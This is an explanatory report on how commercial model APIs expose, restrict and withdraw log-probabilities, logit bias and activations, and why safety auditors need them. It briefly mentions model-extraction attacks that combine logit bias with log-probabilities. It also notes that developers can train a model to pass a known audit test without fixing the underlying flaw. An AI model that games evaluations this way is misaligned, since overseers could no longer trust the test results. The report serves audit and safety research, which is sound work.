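# Logit, log-probability and activation access through commercial model APIs

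## Logits, log-probabilities and activations, and the research that needs them

Most people who use a commercial language model don't have a copy of it. The model runs on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and customers' programs send it text and receive responses through an application programming interface (API). A response always includes the text the model generated, and the developer decides what else to include. It may contain the probabilities behind that text, and in principle it could contain the intermediate numbers the model computed to produce it. Researchers want this extra data because it lets them study how a model behaves and fails far more efficiently than they could from text alone. Competitors could also use it to help copy the model.

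### One token through the model

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every candidate. In practice it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the book's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33 after the words "So long and thanks for".

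A language model first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, about a dozen in a small model and 96 in the largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from that token's current vector and those of earlier tokens. This new vector is the token's activation at that layer, and its length is the model's hidden dimension. The activation mostly represents the current token in the early layers and mostly represents the next token by the last layer.

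One more matrix, the output layer, turns the last activation into scores. *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model*, a university teaching notebook, prints the sizes for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model: 768 numbers go in and 50,257 come out, one for each token in the vocabulary. Those raw scores are the logits. If a is the last activation and W the output layer, then the logits are

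z = LayerNorm(a) W

where LayerNorm is a step that rescales the activation first. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, write the computation in this form. Since 50,257 logits all come from 768 numbers, they cannot vary independently, a fact that researchers later used to recover part of a commercial model through its API.

Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

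pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential of each logit is divided by the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which sum to about 11.21.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Probability after a bias of +2 on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.66 | −0.42 | 0.26 |
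| B | 1.0 | 0.24 | −1.42 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.10 | −2.32 | 0.04 |

The log-probability (logprob for short) is the natural logarithm of a token's probability. It equals the logit minus a constant that all tokens at that position share, so the gap between two tokens is the same in logits and log-probabilities. In the table, the gap between A and B is 1.0 in both, and the gap between B and C is 0.9 in both. Anyone who has the log-probabilities therefore knows the logits except for that constant.

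The last column shows a logit bias, a number that the customer adds to a chosen token's logit before the model's software picks a token. Adding 2 to B's logit raises it to 3.0 and multiplies its exponential by about 7.4, which raises B's probability to 70%. A and C both become less likely, but A is still 6.7 times as likely as C.

The software then chooses a token. It can always take the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. *Large Language Models*, a chapter from an earlier draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, describes a common compromise in which the software divides every logit by a number, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature of 0.5 would raise A's probability from 0.66 to 0.86, and as the temperature approaches zero, the choice becomes greedy. The software adds the chosen token to the context and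 repeats the computation for the next one.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers soon become inconveniently small, so people add log-probabilities instead. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which puts the result on a scale that does not depend on length. A text of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

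To score a text this way, the researcher feeds in all of it, and one forward pass (a single run of the computation) yields a probability for every token, without the model generating anything. This works through an API only if the API returns probabilities for the customer's own text, which is a different service from returning them for text the model wrote.

### The cost of having only text

A customer who gets only text can still estimate the probability of an outcome by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often it occurs, but the estimate has sampling error. If an event has probability p and the customer collects n independent responses, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), the formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives for answers scored as right or wrong. Estimating a probability of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.01 takes 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.01², or 900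 responses. For a token that comes up once in 10,000 times, a standard error of 20% of the true value (0.00002) requires about 250,000 responses.

One response with log-probabilities could replace all of them, provided the API reports that token's probability. APIs that return probabilities usually give only the k most likely tokens at each position (top-k log-probabilities), and a one-in-10,000 token will often fall outside that list.

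Research on memorisation applies the same arithmetic to whole passages. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gave Meta's Llama 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and computed a probability of 0.1431, or about one in seven, that it would continue with the exact original wording. Greedy decoding produced a slightly different continuation, so the usual test, which checks only whether the greedy output matches, would have recorded no verbatim memorisation.

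Testing only for exact wording is still too narrow, because a copy with two words changed raises the same privacy and copyright concerns. For a passage of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are more than a trillion versions with at most two substitutions, too many to score. Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Cooper and colleagues calculate that when near-copies have a total probability of 0.01, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing even one, and that reliably estimating a total of 0.001 takes about 100,000. Their method keeps the 20 or so most likely partial continuations at each step, extends each with its 40 most likely next tokens, and at the end adds up the probabilities of those that are close enough to the original. This gives a guaranteed lower bound on the total probability of near-copies, using about as much computation as 20 samples. The method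 needs the probabilities at every step, so a customer who receives only text could not run it.

The behaviours that worry safety researchers may be too rare to show up in testing but certain to occur in billions of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures. For each test query, they measured the probability p that the model would produce a target behaviour, such as part of a recipe for a dangerous chemical, and converted p to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fitted that line to the ten highest-scoring queries and extended it to estimate the highest p in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, their estimates were within a factor of ten of the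 true value in 86% of the misuse cases.

Most of Jones's team worked at Anthropic and studied its Claude models, so they had the log-probabilities and could compute the probability of a specified harmful sentence in one forward pass. But a model can express the same dangerous information in many different sentences, so the probability of any one of them understates the risk. To count every response that contained a key term, the team had to sample at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries, or a million or more in total. Log-probabilities give the exact probability of a particular sentence, but researchers still have to justify using it as a proxy for the broader risk.

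Even log-probabilities are not enough for some safety questions, such as how likely a model is to show a behaviour that almost no prompt triggers. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a probability is far below 1/n, the average of n samples is almost always zero, so a tester cannot tell a probability of one in ten billion from one ten billion times smaller. Knowing the exact probabilities for the prompts already tried is little help in finding one that triggers the behaviour. Parulekar and Liu therefore search among activations instead of texts. Their method breaks the event into stages, each much more likely than the whole. For example, a one-in-a-billion event could become nine stages with a probability of one in ten each. At every stage, the method keeps the activations that have moved closest to the target output and generates new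 ones near them. The result is early, since they have so far tried the method only on transformers of one, two and four layers, and it relies on a fitted approximation of which activations are typical.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) applied terms from software testing to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, a user can send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as sampling probabilities or activations. White-box access covers the full system, including weights (the model's learned parameters), activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further. Gradients show how a small change in an input or a weight would change the output.

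They also define "de facto white-box" access, in which users can run any procedure they like on the model but cannot copy its parameters. This is the relevant category for a company that fears theft, because it lets outsiders study a model without possessing it. They use a separate term, "outside-the-box" access, for access to documents, training data and internal test results.

Activations are hard to classify. Casper and colleagues list them as an example of grey-box information, but their summary of techniques includes interpretability work, the study of a model's internal computation, only from de facto white-box access upward. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) draws a clearer line, classifying the observation of activations as grey-box and full access to view and change them as white-box. The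 table follows that division.

| What the user gets | Access level | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Black-box | Test sets, hand-written attacks, estimates from repeated sampling |
| Log-probabilities or logits | Grey-box | Direct measurement of probabilities, attacks that use them as a guide |
| Activations, to read | Grey-box | Probes |
| Activations, to read and change, and gradients | De facto white-box if the weights stay on the developer's servers | Steering, attacks on internal representations |
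| The weights themselves | White-box | All of the above, and copying |

An activation endpoint (an API call that returns activations or lets the caller change them) could therefore belong to either of two levels, depending on what it allows.

The main argument for giving outside auditors more than a model's text output is that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists, by producing it, but cannot rule out failures on inputs that weren't tried. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw.

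*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, are easy to repeat, and show how the system would behave in practice. This position conflicts with the Casper paper less than that paper's title suggests, because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when auditors need more. The serious reason for stopping at black-box access is security. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can reveal a model's hidden dimension, and that access to activations and gradients makes reverse engineering easier still.

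### Matching the question to the output

Plenty of research needs only text. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) compares what researchers can learn from closed models, which return only text, and from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A closed model is sufficient for showing that some system can do a task, or for obtaining a mathematical proof that someone can then check. It is also sufficient for proving that a harmful response is possible, since that takes only one example.

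Researchers need log-probabilities to check whether a model's output distribution is well calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. A doctor using a model for diagnosis, for example, would want to know whether its probabilities are reliable in this way. Researchers can ask the model to state its confidence in text, but Michaelov and colleagues warn that the stated number has no guaranteed relation to the probability in the output distribution.

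Some tests depend on the probability of a word that the model would hardly ever choose. In one example from *How Open Must Language Models be*, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something. "Leaves" is an unlikely continuation but makes physical sense, while "water" does not. The test measures whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", which its top choice doesn't show. A list of the most likely tokens may not help either, since both words could be missing from it. Researchers must be able to name a token and get its probability. As of March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model that had offered this since GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1, and of none that returned internal states.

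Log-probabilities mainly save money when researchers compare two models. Miller splits the variance of a test score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers. In an example where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, these parts are 1/12 and 1/6. Reading the probability of the correct answer removes the second part, which is two thirds of the total, so a test needs only a third as many questions for the same precision. Sampling repeatedly approaches that reduction but never reaches it, and six answers per question remove five ninths of the total.

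Setting the temperature to zero stops the answers from varying but doesn't reduce the total variance. Every question then scores either 0 or 1, and in the same example the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which was the original total. Comparing the two models question by question works better. If their scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference between them. This also works with text alone, but the randomness of the answers then lowers the correlation and makes the reduction smaller.

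Miller's shortcut works only when the model answers immediately, which excludes many of today's strongest systems. These reasoning models first write hidden intermediate text, and the probability of the final answer depends on that text. A single response therefore gives the answer's probability after one line of reasoning, but researchers need the average over all the lines of reasoning the model might have taken. Estimating that average requires sampling multiple responses.

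Probes and steering need activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to find out whether the model represents some property. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor with only text can compare answers to users who say they are conservative or liberal, and report that the sampled answers looked the same. With activations, the auditor can also check whether any classifier can tell the two groups apart from the model's activations. If none can, that is stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics, although a weak probe can miss information that is there. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

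Steering tests whether a pattern in a model's activations affects its output or only correlates with it. The researcher edits the activations during a run and checks whether the output changes. Read-only access does not allow this.

Michaelov and colleagues name two problems with closed models that would remain even if an API returned full probabilities. A provider can change the model without changing its name, though log-probabilities can help outsiders notice. The product may also add hidden instructions, filters and search tools to the model, so that a researcher cannot tell which part caused a result.

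Michaelov and colleagues advise using an open-weight model wherever possible, which avoids both difficulties and also supplies logits and activations. Research on the effect of training data may also need the data itself and copies of the model saved during training. Using open-weight models is sound advice for studying language models in general, but it is less help to someone who needs to know whether a particular commercial model is safe, because the probabilities and activations of a different model do not settle that. Michaelov and colleagues accept part of this point, and say that research on the social effects and possible harms of AI should generally look at the systems people use.

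## Log-probabilities and logit bias in OpenAI's API

OpenAI began selling access to its language models through an API in 2020. Since then it has offered log-probabilities, left them out of a new chat service, added them there later, and withheld them from its reasoning models. As of late November 2026, its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, do not return log-probabilities at any setting. A few other recent models seem to return them, but only if the customer turns reasoning off.

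### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

OpenAI served GPT-3 through an endpoint named Completions, which continued whatever text the customer sent. On request, the API also returned log-probabilities for both the continuation and the customer's own text. A researcher could therefore write a sentence with an unlikely ending and see the probability the model assigned to that ending.

In March 2023 OpenAI opened a second endpoint, Chat Completions, for conversational models. It did not offer log-probabilities until 15 December 2023, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). On 4 January 2024 OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page recommends davinci-002, babbage-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as replacements.

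The chat version was more limited than the old one. It returned log-probabilities only for tokens the model generated, and it capped the number of alternatives at each position. Researchers could see some of the other tokens the model might have written, but they couldn't submit a sentence for scoring.

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first reasoning models. Its changelog entry for the release does not mention log-probabilities, so the evidence that these models did not return them comes from users. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user wrote that no reasoning model had returned log-probabilities since o1-preview. In a second thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another user quoted the API's error message, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

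For nearly a year customers could avoid the problem, because OpenAI kept releasing non-reasoning models, such as GPT-4.1 in April 2025. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was a reasoning model, and the API rejected requests for its log-probabilities. The customer who started the thread on GPT-5 had been using log-probabilities from GPT-4o to judge how far to trust answers based on retrieved documents, and could not do this with GPT-5 mini.

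### What the parameters do

As of 4 October 2026, *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for the chat endpoint, defines three relevant parameters. When the first, logprobs, is turned on, the response includes the log-probability of each token in the model's message.

The second, top_logprobs, is a whole number from 0 to 20 that sets how many of the most likely tokens the API lists at each position. It works only when logprobs is on. OpenAI warns that the list may be shorter than requested.

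The 20 listed tokens are a tiny part of a model's vocabulary, but their probabilities set an upper bound on the probability of every other token. An unlisted token can't be more likely than the last one on the list, or have more probability than the listed tokens leave over. If the probabilities of the 20 listed tokens add up to 0.97 and the least likely has a probability of 0.002, every other token has a probability of at most 0.002. That may be enough to show that an answer is rare, but it can't show which of two rare answers is more likely.

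The third parameter, logit_bias, lets the customer set a bias from −100 to 100 for each token on a list. If a token had probability p, a bias of b changes it to

p′ = p exp(b) / (1 − p + p exp(b))

A bias of +1 therefore raises a probability of 10% to about 23%, and a bias of −1 lowers it to about 4%. OpenAI says that a bias of −100 should ban the token and a bias of +100 should force the model to choose it. A bias of +100 multiplies the token's odds by exp(100), or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, which outweighs almost any difference between logits.

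Combining a logit bias with a list of log-probabilities reveals more than using either alone. OpenAI changed how the two interact after researchers combined them in a 2024 attack. The reference page gives the parameters' ranges and warns that support varies, especially among newer reasoning models, but it doesn't list which models accept each parameter.

OpenAI now recommends a newer endpoint, Responses, which it released in March 2025. Customers request log-probabilities there by adding an entry to the "include" field, and set the number of alternatives with top_logprobs.

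### The reasoning-effort rule

Access to log-probabilities on OpenAI's recent models depends on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how many tokens of hidden reasoning the model writes before it answers. OpenAI introduced the setting for o1 in December 2024. With GPT-5.1, on 13 November 2025, it added a level called "none", at which the model answers directly. Log-probabilities became available again at the same time, which OpenAI had not announced, according to a user in the GPT-5.2 thread who tried it and received them.

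According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept logprobs only when reasoning effort is set to "none", and return an error at any other level. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano don't have that level, so they return an error for any request that includes logprobs. The same restrictions apply to temperature and to top_p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens.

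At first the rule was easy to satisfy, because "none" was the default for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI changed the default to "medium" with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The next family, GPT-5.6, kept "none" as an option, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* contains no instructions about log-probabilities.

In the October 2026 version of *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells customers to remove logprobs and top_logprobs from their requests whenever reasoning effort is not "none". Neither GPT-6.1 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra, then the most capable model in the family, offers "none", so this applies to every request to either model. OpenAI also wrote in its *Changelog* on 3 September, the day it released Astra, that the model does not support log-probabilities.

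By late November OpenAI had added GPT-6.1 Terra to the guide as another model that offers "none", and had kept the rule. GPT-6.2, released on 17 November, is stricter. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells anyone who has been using "none" to switch to "low", and all customers to drop the log-probability parameters.

| Model | Release date | Offers "none" | Log-probabilities in OpenAI's documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
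| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | 7 August 2025 | No | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Yes, by default | Only at "none" |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | Yes, by default | Only at "none" |
| GPT-5.6 family | 9 July 2026 | Yes | Not stated in the guide |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | No | No |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | Yes | Implied at "none" |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | No | No |
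| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October 2026 | Yes | Implied at "none" |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | No | No |

OpenAI only implies that GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra support the parameters. It tells customers when to remove them but doesn't explicitly say that they work otherwise. A researcher planning a study around one of these models should send a test request first.

According to the documentation, safety researchers can get log-probabilities only for OpenAI's weaker models. OpenAI describes Luna as its fastest and cheapest GPT-6 model and Terra as fast and efficient, but recommends Astra for the most demanding work. The Sol line lost log-probability access within a week, when OpenAI followed GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol, which lacks the "none" setting.

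When a model does return log-probabilities, they describe its behaviour with reasoning off. Most customers of GPT-6.1 Terra will probably use the default reasoning effort, "medium", and a model that reasons first may refuse requests it would otherwise accept, or accept requests it would otherwise refuse. A measurement at "none" is therefore good evidence of how the model behaves for customers who also use "none", but only indirect evidence of how it behaves for the rest.

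For GPT-5.4 with reasoning effort set to "none", OpenAI suggests asking the model in the prompt to outline its steps before it answers. This is a partial workaround, because the steps are part of the visible message and their tokens should come with log-probabilities. But the model may reason differently in a visible outline than in hidden text.

### Possible reasons for the rule

OpenAI gives no reason for the rule in these guides or in its changelog, and the error message only restates it. One possible technical reason is that hidden reasoning makes the log-probabilities of the visible answer harder to interpret. The rule's scope gives this some support, because OpenAI also withdraws temperature and top_p when reasoning is on, and a customer who sets those learns nothing directly about the model's probabilities. On this view, OpenAI stopped supporting a group of older sampling features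 in that mode.

But the company also withheld log-probabilities for gpt-5-chat-latest, the version of GPT-5 that answered without reasoning first. In another forum thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user reported that the model accepted temperature, top_p and logit_bias but rejected logprobs. A user in the thread on GPT-5 reported the same rejection. A wish to make the model harder to copy could explain this case, but the difficulty of interpreting answers after hidden reasoning cannot. For the reasoning models, outsiders might also infer that the company wanted to protect the hidden reasoning itself.

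The same user also offered a more specific theory, without evidence, that OpenAI had already been computing a second, altered softmax so that customers would not see the probabilities of special tokens (control markers that do not appear in the text), and had probably given up on the feature as a result. OpenAI has not confirmed any of these explanations, and more than one could be true.

### Faults that users reported

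Customers have also had trouble getting log-probabilities from models that are supposed to return them, according to users' posts on OpenAI's forum, which are the only evidence here. In the first post of a thread on GPT-5.2, from around March 2026, a customer reported that requests to that model had started failing with a server error, although reasoning effort was set to "none". The same requests had worked until a few days earlier, and GPT-5.1 still worked.

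Another user then tested four models and could not reproduce that failure, but found a related one. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per position, the highest number the user tried. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned one, but gave a server error when the user requested two or more.

Limiting the list to one entry removes much of the feature's value for research. A researcher normally needs both "yes" and "no" in the list to compare their probabilities at the same position, but a single entry is usually just the answer the model was going to give anyway.

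The failures look more like a bug than a hidden policy. A server error (code 500) means something went wrong on OpenAI's side, whereas a deliberate refusal has its own codes and messages, as one user pointed out. The last post in the thread also reports that GPT-5.4 had started returning 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

Some failures produce no error. The user who tested four models found that setting top_logprobs without also adding the entry to "include" returned an apparently successful response without log-probabilities. Log-probabilities can also be missing when a request uses Structured Outputs, a feature that forces the response into a format the customer has specified. In a post titled *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reported sending GPT-5.1 the same short greeting twice and getting nine log-probabilities without Structured Outputs and none with it. The user saw the same problem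 on GPT-5.2.

GPT-4.1 did return log-probabilities with Structured Outputs, so the two features can work together. The combination suits research tasks like this user's, who wanted the model to choose a label from a fixed set and planned to use the log-probability as a measure of its confidence. This is a single, undated report, and OpenAI may have fixed the fault since.

### The retirement of older models

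Researchers who wanted log-probabilities without these complications could keep using older models, but OpenAI has been shutting them down. In September 2025 it announced that davinci-002, babbage-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which it had offered as replacements for GPT-3, would be shut down on 28 September 2026. It now suggests GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-5 mini for users of all three. GPT-5 mini does not return log-probabilities and is also due to be shut down, on 11 December 2026.

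On 22 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down a larger group of models on 23 October, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4.1 nano and the first version of GPT-4o. The group also included o1, o3-mini and o4-mini, but these were reasoning models and did not offer log-probabilities. By 18 November OpenAI had removed the whole group from its list of upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that the closures went ahead.

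Any study of a closed model becomes harder to check after the model is shut down, and the loss is greater if the study used log-probabilities. Suppose a team measured the probability that GPT-4 Turbo gave to "yes" on a thousand questions. If the team saved the full list of alternatives, others can still recalculate the results or look up the probability of "no", but if it saved only the figure for "yes", they can't recover the other probabilities. Either way, nobody can test whether a different wording would have changed the answers, or add new questions.

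A team that relied on log-probabilities can't repeat its study on GPT-6.2 to see how the newer model compares, because GPT-6.2 doesn't return them, though it could have if it had counted "yes" answers in sampled text instead. The team could use GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off, if log-probabilities work there as the documentation implies. But it would then be comparing an old model with one of OpenAI's weaker current ones, and would learn little about how the company's strongest models have changed.

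OpenAI said it was making these closures to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model, and for the September group it also mentioned declining use. It did not mention log-probabilities. Customers who replied to *Deprecation notice*, a forum thread that reproduces the company's email, found these reasons unconvincing. One had spent a long time fine-tuning models that would disappear, and another planned to move to open-weight or other companies' models.

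In July 2026 a user in that thread listed the models that would survive the announced closures, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini and two later versions of GPT-4o, and warned that the list might not last until the end of the year. On 14 October OpenAI announced that it would shut down these five models on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance concerns require less, but it gave three months and cited no such concern. In some cases a customer may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by negotiating dedicated capacity with OpenAI's sales team.

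OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all five. If OpenAI keeps to its schedule, from mid-January the only text models with documented support for log-probabilities will be reasoning models with reasoning turned off. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5.1, the first model to offer that setting, on 1 April 2027.

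## What Google, Anthropic, xAI, Chinese developers and open-weight hosts return

Researchers who can't get log-probabilities from OpenAI's strongest models have few closed alternatives. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible API ignores requests for them, and Google appears to have stopped returning them starting with Gemini 3. In 2025, xAI returned them for every model it offered through one popular gateway. Most of the other services that return them host open-weight models.

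### The OpenRouter count

OpenRouter is a gateway that gives customers access to more than 500 models from more than 60 providers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used it in late 2025 to count how many services return log-probabilities. They listed 813 endpoints, each of which is one model on one provider's servers. They sent every endpoint the letter "x" and asked for one token, and 710 answered. Many of the rest failed only because of rate limits, especially on free models. The researchers then sent the 710 the same request with log-probabilities turned on, and 164 (23%) returned some.

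Fireworks AI, a host of open-weight models, and Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, returned 5 alternatives at each position. xAI returned 8, and all the others returned 20. OpenAI returned 20 for GPT-4o, which Azure also sells, so the cap depends on the seller as well as the model. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) also lists 5 for Azure's OpenAI service and 20 for GPT-4 from OpenAI.

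The 23% is a share of endpoints, not of models or customers' use. A popular open-weight model can appear many times, once for each company that hosts it. In a related study of unannounced model changes, Chauvin and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of 189 endpoints from ten providers. By their figures, 152 belonged to hosts of open-weight models or to DeepSeek, which releases its weights. The other 37 belonged to OpenAI, Azure and xAI, and none to Google or Anthropic.

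A gateway can also hide features that a provider offers directly. Chauvin and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 output tokens through OpenRouter on 24 September 2025, while OpenAI's own API still accepted them. A test that requests a single token would miss log-probabilities on such an endpoint.

### Google

Google sells access to its Gemini models through the Gemini API, which requires only an API key, and through Vertex AI, a part of its cloud business that it has renamed the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The two services have often had different rules for log-probabilities, and both have changed them with little warning. When Gemini 1.5 was current, a user reached a daily limit after three requests, according to the Google developer forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level*.

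Google officially introduced log-probabilities on Vertex AI on 16 July 2025. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, overstated their value by announcing that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". Log-probabilities show which other tokens the model might have chosen but not how it arrived at them.

In Dong's example, Gemini labels a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant as positive, negative or neutral. "Neutral" has a log-probability of −0.0214 (a probability of 97.9%), "Positive" −4.8219 (0.8%) and "Negative" −5.6293 (0.4%). Dong suggests asking a person to check the label when the top two probabilities are close, or accepting a label only if its probability is above a threshold such as 90%.

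Three months later, the feature stopped working for Gemini 2.5 models on the Gemini API. Users in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reported that their requests began failing around 24 October 2025 and they had seen no announcement. Gemini 2.0 Flash still returned log-probabilities, and one user found that Gemini 2.5 Pro returned them on Vertex AI.

Vertex AI followed in early 2026, when the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro began returning the error "Logprobs is not supported for this model", according to another forum thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. One user wrote that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning log-probabilities too. But J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, was still getting them from Gemini 2.5 Flash in mid-2026, so that failure was either temporary or limited to some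 customers.

J_Kvt asked whether logprobs were missing from the newer models because of a bug or a decision. Someone who appears to be on Google's forum staff replied that this was intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models", but gave no reason.

Google's documentation suggests otherwise. As of late 2026, Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API*, which Google has updated for Gemini 4, still describes two parameters for log-probabilities. `responseLogprobs` returns them for the tokens the model chose, and `logprobs` adds the 1 to 20 most likely tokens at each position. The reference doesn't name any model that lacks the feature, and Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* warns only that the available parameters may differ between models. This may be why Liu and colleagues, writing in April 2026, list Gemini as returning the top 20.

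It is unclear whether Gemini 4 returns log-probabilities. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe the features of the four main models, released in October and November 2026, but do not mention log-probabilities. Users cannot turn off Gemini 4's reasoning or reduce it to the "minimal" level that earlier models offered, so any log-probabilities it did return would be for an answer that followed hidden reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6.2, which also always reasons, returns none.

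Google's log-probabilities cover only generated text, even on the models that return them. Google Cloud's code reference specifies one entry per decoding step, so a customer can't submit a sentence and get its probability. Google's parameters also don't include a logit bias. Customers can set presence and frequency penalties, but these act on tokens that have already appeared in the output, and customers can't choose which ones. According to Pydantic, which makes software for connecting programs to language models, log-probabilities work only on Vertex AI and only when the response isn't streamed.

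Google has left log-probabilities out of some other interfaces. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, LossFunctionary noted that the newer Interactions API had no fields for them. A reply said Google had simplified the interface to return only the model's top output. Google's endpoint for requests in OpenAI's format also rejected the logprobs parameter when Jiri_Podivin tried it with Gemini 2.0 Flash, as described in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*.

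Google has withdrawn other features besides log-probabilities. Citing Google's migration guide, the software developer Schmalbach reported on a personal blog that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the settings that control how randomly they choose tokens. As with OpenAI's similar restrictions, Google may just be dropping older controls, or it may also want to make its models harder to copy.

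Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most recent Gemini model for which users confirmed log-probabilities in 2026, is close to retirement. Google Cloud said it would retire Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash no earlier than 16 October 2026. One customer reported in *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* receiving a notice that Flash would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" that month, so some customers may be able to keep it for longer. A user pointed out in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* that the smaller Flash-Lite had a retirement date of 20 October on Vertex AI but none on the Gemini API.

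### Anthropic

Anthropic offers an interface that lets customers use Claude models in programs written for OpenAI's API. Its documentation page, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, marks OpenAI's logprobs, top_logprobs and logit_bias parameters as "Ignored". The page is current as of late 2026, since its sample code uses Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic ignores the log-probability and logit-bias parameters instead of rejecting them, so a request that includes them still succeeds, but the response has no log-probabilities and the bias isn't applied. A researcher who uses the bias to ban a word on GPT-4.1 and then moves the experiment to Claude might not notice that Claude can still use the word, which makes the comparison between the models unfair.

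The compatibility page does not describe Anthropic's own interface, the Messages API. Liu and colleagues list Claude as returning no probabilities, without distinguishing between the Messages API and the compatibility interface.

They also credit Claude with giving customers control over how it picks tokens, but Anthropic has since reduced that control. On Claude 4.7 and later models, the compatibility interface returns an error for any temperature below 1 and treats higher values as 1. Researchers can still estimate a probability by counting responses, because sampling at a temperature of 1 follows the model's own probabilities. But they can't use greedy decoding, which the usual test for verbatim memorisation requires.

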